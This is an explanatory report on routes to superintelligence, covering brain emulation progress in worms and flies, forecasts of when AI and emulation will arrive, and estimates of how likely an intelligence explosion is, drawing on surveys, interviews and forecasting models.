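Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the connections from medical brain scans, which are far too coarse to show a synapse, so the simulation did not copy any particular person's brain. In 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and its Japanese partners simulated the whole mouse cortex in much finer detail on the Fugaku supercomputer, also without a complete wiring map.

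### Setting the missing values

Even a perfect connectome omits many of the numbers needed to simulate a brain. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes or how easily the receiving neuron fires.

In small animals, researchers can record the activity of many neurons and adjust the model until it behaves the same way. That will not work for a whole mammal's brain, because the tissue scatters light, which hides everything deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. The largest recording covers about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, little more than 1% of the brain, and samples them only twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where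 researchers can measure both, and then applying that relation to mammals.

The model also needs a body, real or simulated, to supply sensations and carry out movements. It is unclear how closely this body has to match the original. Skilled movements depend on limb length and muscle strength, and hormones from the rest of the body affect mood. But people who lose limbs or organs keep their memories and personality, so an approximate body may be enough if the model can adapt to it.

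### Simulated worms and flies

Forty years after the worm's connectome was mapped, no simulation can reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons drove the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm added that feedback in 2024. It modelled 136 of the 302 neurons in great detail, and its simulated body zigzagged towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. The wiring map did not determine the properties of the synapses, so BAAIWorm's developers had to adjust them until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

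Fly models have got further with less adjustment. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain. In their model, a neuron builds up charge from the signals it receives, gradually loses that charge, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. They gave every neuron the same properties. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant for the whole brain, and made it positive or negative depending on the neurotransmitter.

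The researchers chose the constant by stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons and trying different values until the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons respond during feeding and grooming, and which ones a fly needs for those behaviours. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. The model left out learning, the direct electrical links between neurons, and nearly all the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond. Unlike a living brain, it also had no activity until someone stimulated it.

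Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) showed another way to fill in missing values. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained its unknown properties until it could detect movement in film clips. Many of the simulated neurons then responded to the same features as the corresponding neurons in real flies. The result depended heavily on using the correct wiring.

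In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected the 2024 brain model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes the connection as a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Software turns an event such as dust on an antenna into activity in the matching sensory neurons and lets the activity spread through the model. It then reads a few output neurons that control turning, forward speed and feeding. The 2024 map stops at the neck and lacks the nerve-cord circuits that coordinate a real fly's legs, so other software has to turn "forward" into steps. A separate model handles vision.

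Eon calls this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company had released the brain model but not the link to the body, which was the new part. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says the fly behaves with 91% accuracy, but that figure comes from the 2024 experiments, in which the model had no body. The article also notes that the Eon fly cannot form memories because the model's synapses cannot change.

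The male fly map of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, which should make it easier to connect a brain model to a body. Within days, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most lacked a complete path from sensation to movement. In some, a separately trained program produced the behavior.

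Sandberg and Bostrom rank brain emulations by how much they reproduce. A "functional" emulation must show a good range of a brain's normal activity, such as waking and sleeping states. A better one shows all the behaviour and learning of its species, and a still better one is recognizable as a particular individual. The fly models reproduce some real circuits surprisingly well, but they are not yet functional emulations.

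### What a wiring map leaves out

Many neuroscientists doubt that wiring is enough, because behaviour also depends on the brain's chemical state and on the rules by which synapses change. The best evidence comes from the worm. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while watching the others, and measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the paths predicted from the connectome, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, an important class of these chemicals, and none of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

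Learning is a separate difficulty because a scan shows a brain at only one moment. The scan may contain what the animal has already learned without showing how it would learn anything new. An emulated scientist with fixed synapses might remember their whole career before the scan but forget each new experiment by the next day.

Shiu's model partly answers this objection, because it predicted a great deal about real flies from only a wiring map and one constant. But feeding and grooming are largely innate, and fly brains are wired very similarly from one individual to the next. Mineault contrasts fly brains with the mammalian cortex, where learning shapes much more of the function. The model's success is therefore weak evidence that a wiring map would capture a person's memories.

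A better reply is that much of the missing information leaves physical traces. Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. AI can often identify a neuron's main neurotransmitter from electron-microscope images alone. Expansion microscopy can show more than 20 kinds of protein in the same piece of tissue and reveal the electrical links that the fly model left out.

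The rules of learning are probably much the same for all synapses of a given type. If so, researchers could work them out in living animals and in human tissue removed during surgery, then reuse them in every emulation. The scan would have to capture only what differs between people. This makes the objection less serious, but nobody knows how many such rules there are or whether the list of relevant molecules is complete. Two participants at the 2007 workshop suspected that emulation would at first need levels 8 or 9, which include the state and position of protein complexes throughout each cell. No current scanning method can record that for a whole brain.

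A model with the wrong settings can also match the data, because different combinations of settings may produce the same activity in one experiment and different activity in the next. Flies would allow a stricter test. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, and they can learn to avoid things. Researchers could train a fly, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation had the same habits and remembered the training. If it did, that would be much better evidence of an accurate copy than a virtual fly's ability to walk.

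### Copying, speed and the feedback loop

Suppose someone emulated a neuroscientist, and the emulation could still learn. If it took up 2,000 terabytes, a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second could copy it in about 11 hours, and the copy would already be a trained researcher.

An emulation with ten times as much computing power could think up to ten times as fast, as long as the chips could exchange signals quickly enough. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would together do 10,000 years of human thinking in a year. But if the first emulations ran as slowly as the human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues, a year's thinking would take at least 65 years. Each copy would need its own computing power, so a fixed set of machines could run either a few fast emulations or many slow ones.

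The feedback loop would start once emulations found ways to run emulations with less computing. If they halved the computing that each one needs, the same machines could run twice as many. The equations for AI researchers would apply to emulations too, including the limits set by experiments and by ideas that get harder to find. Early savings could be large. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to include more detail than later ones, because nobody will know at first what is safe to leave out. By their estimates, going from level 6 to level 4 would cut the computing requirement ten-million-fold, though only once.

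The generation time would depend on what the emulations were improving. They could try more efficient software on a copy within hours or days. Better chips would still take months or years to design and manufacture. Testing a change to the mind itself might require the altered copy to study or work for a year of its own time, which would take less than four days at a hundred times human speed. These times are all far shorter than a human generation, but none could shrink to zero, so growth could be explosive without reaching a mathematical singularity.

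Operators could try to make the emulations more intelligent as well as faster by adding neurons or altering how readily synapses change. They could keep what worked and restore a saved version when something went wrong. However, engineers would find it hard to improve a brain on purpose if they had copied it without understanding it. Emulated researchers might make faster progress by working on ordinary AI, in which case the self-improvement loop would become one of AI improving AI. Emulations may also arrive too late to start a loop, since the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

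## When each technology is expected to arrive

Forecasts of when AI will match the best human researchers range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later. Most forecasters place human brain emulation in the 2040s or later. People selected as embryos for intelligence could hardly start work as researchers before about 2050.

A forecast's date depends heavily on the event it describes. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents gave the chance of an event by a set year or the year by which it would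 reach a set chance.

### AI: from 2027 to 2034 and back

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of one another in 2027. Kokotajlo later said that when the group published the scenario, it had expected these systems later than 2027. Eli Lifland, another member, had a median forecast of 2030 for the superhuman programmer.

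In December 2025 the group released a new model that put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how much automated coding would speed up research, and how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI qualifies as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans, at virtually all mental work, is twice their lead over the median professional.

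Most of the delay came from correcting the earlier model. With typical settings, the date for a superhuman programmer moved by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power too | about 1 year |
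| Other settings, mainly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would improve twice as fast forever. The model left out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and a programming error also exaggerated how much early AI would help.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates only slightly earlier, but in November 2026 all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that can do all of AI research and makes human researchers obsolete. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts, which Mowshowitz quotes, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

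The largest cause was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Earlier evidence had also suggested that progress was speeding up. METR had once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the new rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes software forecasts made on 14 January that seemed much too conservative a month later.

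Kokotajlo had expected a slowdown because he thought companies could not keep increasing the computing power they used to train models through trial and error as quickly as they had been. He had given the acceleration that followed only about a 4% chance.

He had also written down in advance what would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if benchmark scores kept rising at the same pace or faster, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. Benchmark scores then rose faster, while Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue is growing about threefold a year, which is between his two thresholds.

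The group also uses revenue for a cruder forecast. In late 2025 the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. If growth slowed to threefold a year, revenue would get there almost two years later, in late 2033. The forecast is weak evidence, because every earlier industry stopped growing that fast long before it became most of the economy.

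The group delayed its headline date by seven years and then reversed most of the delay, all within 19 months, so a forecast of this kind can easily be wrong by several years. Lifland's own range was already very wide in December 2025, when he gave the replacement of a company's coders a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

### Other forecasts for AI

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, also moved his forecast much earlier. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, described his earlier timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). His two main reasons were AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science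 research and reports of faster progress at Anthropic. In lectures that month, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicted much faster gains in capability within a year or two.

Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only a couple of months. Patel expects AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026).

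The AI Futures Project and Christiano both relied on METR's report for their forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, some of the November revisions will prove too large. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks most people were right to move their dates earlier, but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

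Ege Erdil, co-author of the study of explosive economic growth, is much more cautious. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil gave about 2045 for AI able to do everything people can do remotely. His estimate has therefore also moved earlier, though the two events may not be identical. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

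In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of reaching that level.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 90% chance that something similar would exist within ten years, and thought it could come much sooner (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*). In December 2025, before most of the evidence that moved the other forecasts,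 a combination of questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AI that can do almost everything by 2030.

The best evidence for later dates comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work, and finds that the tasks AI completes in practice are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Much of the real work is vaguer and messier than benchmark tasks.

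Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied. But a superhuman AI researcher would also have to do the messy work, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect later dates than benchmark scores alone suggest.

Some older forecasts look close to current ones. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and from 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Both based their dates on the computing power of the brain. The AI Futures Project considers this method's record surprisingly good, but Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, then moved his date to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not arrived, and their agreement with current forecasts does not show that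 they are right.

### Brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a date by generating 100,000 possible futures on a computer. In each one, emulation arrives when the slowest of three developments is complete:

- a project can afford enough computing power to run a brain in real time, on a budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a machine can scan a whole human brain in enough detail;
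- neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a working model.

Sandberg randomly varied the required detail, the budget, the future price of computing and the speed of research within ranges he chose. Among the simulated futures in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. He warned that the results largely reflect his own guesses.

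In a fifth of the futures, computers never became powerful enough. That share depended heavily on the data about past computer prices. With an older set of price data, the share rose to 51%, although the median moved only five years, to 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the model made the price of computing level off too soon, by about 2040. Sandberg later tested a version in which prices kept falling.

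Computing power was the last thing to arrive in 56% of his futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In the typical future, emulation needed a detailed electrical model of every neuron, which would take roughly ten thousand times the power of the largest supercomputers of 2026. If the simpler models in more recent estimates are enough, the date depends mainly on scanning and neuroscience, and emulation could come earlier and with less warning. When computing power is the last thing to arrive, people can watch emulations of smaller animals improve for years, but a missing piece of neuroscience might be discovered suddenly, when plenty of computing power is already available.

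Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, based newer estimates on trends in the technology and conversations with dozens of experts. He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the late 2090s.

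His date is also for something easier than copying a particular scientist. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain without any one person's memories and personality, because researchers would probably combine data from many people. An emulated scientist who could join a research team on the first day would come later.

The next few years will test this schedule. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the facilities for a complete map of the brain's wiring by 2033. Large brain projects have disappointed before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union later spent roughly €1 billion over a decade on a wider programme with related goals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) reports that several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than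 its planners expected.

### Biological enhancement

Parents can already choose embryos by predicted intelligence, so the delay before selection affects research is mostly the time children take to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen in the spring of 2027 would be born around the start of 2028 and begin research in 2052, aged 24. If that researcher found a better method of selection within five years, the first child to benefit would start work in about 2082.

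The stronger methods, embryo editing and repeated selection, would start later. If governments followed Smith and Hunt's advice to wait ten years and clinics edited the first embryo in 2036, the resulting person would begin research in about 2061. Repeated selection can't begin until scientists can grow mature human eggs from stem cells. If such eggs became safe to use in 2035, which would be fast, and a laboratory then spent five years on repeated selection, the resulting person would begin research in about 2065.

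For a drug or implant that makes adults more intelligent, there is no trend from which to estimate a date.

### The order of arrival

The main forecasts are:

| Forecaster and date | Event | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence | Scenario | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | Model | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Models and judgement | 2027 |
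| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | Models and judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Judgement | about 33% within a year |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | Judgement | by 2030 |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Judgement | median 2034 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Judgement | median 2040 |
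| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AI able to do almost everything | Combined forecasts | 50% by 2030 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Survey | median 2047 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human brain emulation | Simulated futures | median 2064 |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human brain emulation | Trends and interviews | late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Example above | A researcher chosen as an embryo in 2027 | Arithmetic | 2052 |

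In nearly every comparison of these technologies, AI is expected to arrive first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom thought true superintelligence might plausibly come first through AI, although he considered that path very uncertain. He was confident that brain emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the technologies it needed did not yet exist. He thought biological enhancement was feasible, especially through repeated embryo selection, but would be slower and lead at best to weak forms of superintelligence. He considered brain implants an unlikely route.

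His ranking has held up well so far, since AI has advanced much faster than the other two. But no route has produced superintelligence yet, so the most important part of his forecast is still untested.

### How one technology changes the others' dates

The dates for emulation mostly assume that AI remains a useful tool. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the case where AI overtakes people first. It argues that advanced AI could quickly take over tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing software, but that preparing and imaging the tissue would remain physical work. Scanning a human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

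The steps also have to happen in order. Researchers would need some understanding of how neurons learn before they could test a mouse emulation, and a working mouse emulation before they risked destroying a human brain by scanning it. Neurons grown for experiments take months to mature. The article therefore puts the minimum delay after human-level AI at about six months, if everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion, but describes more than a year as likelier. If AI reached that level in 2030, a human emulation might follow in 2031 or 2032 instead of the late 2040s.

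Schons is more sceptical. He expects AI to speed up some steps greatly, but doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of steps, many of which depend on chemistry and on laboratory skills that take years to learn. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. His objection is strong against AI that helps today's laboratories, but weaker against AI that could run thousands of laboratories at once. Even with the second kind, checking that an emulation learns as its original did could take months or years.

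Brain research seems to do much less for AI. The same article estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring it forward by only about three months. The estimate is rough, and a discovery about how brains learn from so few examples could speed up AI far more than the average finding. But researchers have not yet worked out the brain's method, and AI companies already have one that is improving quickly.

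AI could also help geneticists by improving polygenic scores or finding a way to mature eggs from stem cells. That would increase the gain from selection and make the stronger methods available sooner, but children would still take just as long to grow up. Even if a perfect score were available tomorrow, the first children selected with it would not become researchers until the 2050s.

On most of the AI forecasts, the first researchers selected as embryos would therefore arrive too late to help start an intelligence explosion. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2050. Alexander's figures imply a less than 25% chance that his easier milestone would not be reached by then, and the 2023 survey's median of 2047 implies a chance of a little under half for its own milestone.

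Enhanced researchers would matter more if AI stalled or if governments held it back for a generation. A government pause would have to last far longer than the few months that AI companies are now discussing. It might also have to cover brain emulation, which on Schons's central estimate would arrive a few years before the child chosen in 2027 finished studying.

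## How likely an intelligence explosion is

A probability for an intelligence explosion is a degree of confidence, because there are no past explosions from which to calculate a frequency, as an insurer can with house fires. Someone who gives an explosion a 20% chance would consider odds of four to one against it fair. One outcome can't prove that number wrong, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. A forecaster who makes many predictions can be checked, because about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should occur, but no forecaster has such a record for intelligence explosions. Forecasters therefore often split the event into steps that are easier to judge.

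### Nielsen's chain

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, an essay from around 2011, split Vinge's scenario into three events:

- A: within a century, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans;
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until it far exceeds ours;
- C: this transforms the world enormously.

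C can't happen without B, or B without A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could hold, rather than what the true values were. He was guided mainly by people's tendency to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He argued that anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance within a century was claiming a deep understanding of human thought that nobody had. He thought a 99% chance left too little room for unknown obstacles and for the collapse of civilization, to which he gave at least a few percent.

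| | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| P(C) | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

The lowest figure, one chance in 500, requires pessimism at every step. Nielsen concluded that people who call the singularity nonsense should give a detailed argument for that view.

His readers objected that the answer depends on how many steps one names. If every step gets a probability between 20% and 80% because people can argue it either way, a longer chain makes the event look less likely:

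| Steps | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 11% |

Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing if the probabilities are consistent, because the parts must multiply to the same number as before. When one reader offered a longer chain with low values, Nielsen pointed out that it implied a 99% chance that someone would design a working AI and nobody would ever run it. His mathematics was right and the check is useful, but the objection does apply to how he chose his ranges. The range for each step has to come from evidence about that step, and he gave every step nearly the same range, largely because nobody knew enough to be confident. If he had divided event A into three equally likely steps, each would have needed a probability of at least 46% to keep his minimum of 10% for A.

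Another reader worried that the method would give a respectable probability to any speculation, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen answered with the example of Bertrand Russell's teapot, imagined in orbit around Saturn. A tiny probability is justified there because we know how few spacecraft have gone to Saturn and how carefully engineers weigh them. We have no comparable knowledge that rules out an intelligence explosion.

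The chain also covers only one way AI could transform the world. Minds no cleverer than ours could have enormous effects if people could copy them like software and run them fast, as a commenter noted and Nielsen agreed. If human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving and then a 50% chance of leading to an explosion, and an explosion has an 80% chance of transforming the world, the chain gives 32%. If human-level AI without an explosion still had a 50% chance of transforming the world, that would add 20 points, bringing the total to 52%. Noah Smith, who published Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

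### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of answers comes from surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the results for 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents had to imagine that unaided machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to say what would follow. About 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023. The median answers were:

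| After machines surpass people at every task | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Respondents also judged the argument, much like Good's, that if AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

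The medians hide wide disagreement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first report on the 2016 survey, shows that the middle half of respondents put the chance of explosive progress within two years at between 5% and 50%. The medians stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even though the date by which respondents expected machines to surpass people at everything moved 13 years earlier. Perhaps researchers thought the arrival of ChatGPT was no evidence about what would happen after machines reached that point, or perhaps many just chose round numbers.

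The two years in these questions also start late, only once machines surpass people at every task, including the work of electricians and surgeons. AI might automate AI research years earlier, and an explosion could be over before the two years began. The 10% and 20% are therefore poor estimates of the chance that an explosion happens at all.

AI Impacts, which runs the series, carried out a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

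A newer but much smaller poll shows how much the answers depend on definitions. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% thought that AI could already help make a better version of itself and continue the process with little human involvement. Another 21% expected this within two years, and 3% said it would never happen. Such a loop could still be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

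### Twenty-five interviews

The interviews by Field and colleagues are better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many hold each view. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. They asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics.

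Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer described an intelligence explosion as growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension" that eventually needs no people. The interviewer then asked whether the participant expected this to happen and whether they doubted any part of it, but did not require them to give a probability.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though a person can believe this and still think an explosion is unlikely.

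Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff had seen earlier objections proved wrong, but their employers can profit from exaggeration and attract people who believe in the technology. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said raising the subject could make someone look like a crackpot. A sample with more academics would probably have been more sceptical.

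### Forecasts for the years before 2029

In a discussion Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His own wording was 10–20% over the next three years. He meant a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data and might fit ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify a higher number. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, because he expects AI research to be fully automated soon and progress to accelerate greatly after that.

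The outcome would be little evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. If the explosion happens before 2029, the 50% forecast will have given that outcome 2.5 times as much probability as the 20% forecast. If it doesn't, the 20% forecast will have given the actual outcome only 1.6 times as much probability as the 50% forecast. The two men agreed that the difference between them was not huge and that a plan is needed in either case.

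An earlier study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute set a lower threshold, a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress was measured in effective compute, which counts both increases in computing and improvements in algorithms. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups would presumably have given a full intelligence explosion a lower probability.

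The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% when asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, while the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50% only when asked to suppose that a panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

The groups differed far more about the effects on society. The experts gave a median probability of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave less than 0.5% to each, and the gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. Superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events. The study had only 18 participants, so its results are suggestive at best, and it predates METR's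 finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

### The case made by Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues make the most prominent recent case that an intelligence explosion is possible. The 22 co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at its recent pace, it will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

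After full automation, progress would speed up if the returns to research were above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using the average values from that work, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

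They do not estimate how likely this is. In September 2026 they wrote that the productivity gains from AI had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The 17-month figure also assumes full automation, constant returns, and no shortage of computing power or data.

The estimated returns are very uncertain. Their 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have needed bigger computers. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates too high for a loop running on fixed hardware. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

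The evidence shows that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but not that one is likely. The call for governments to prepare depends mainly on how much is at stake, and would be reasonable even if the probability were well below Kokotajlo's estimate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Long-range forecasts of superhuman machines have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and none was built. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left, but it is so wide that a correct prediction would not show much precision. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

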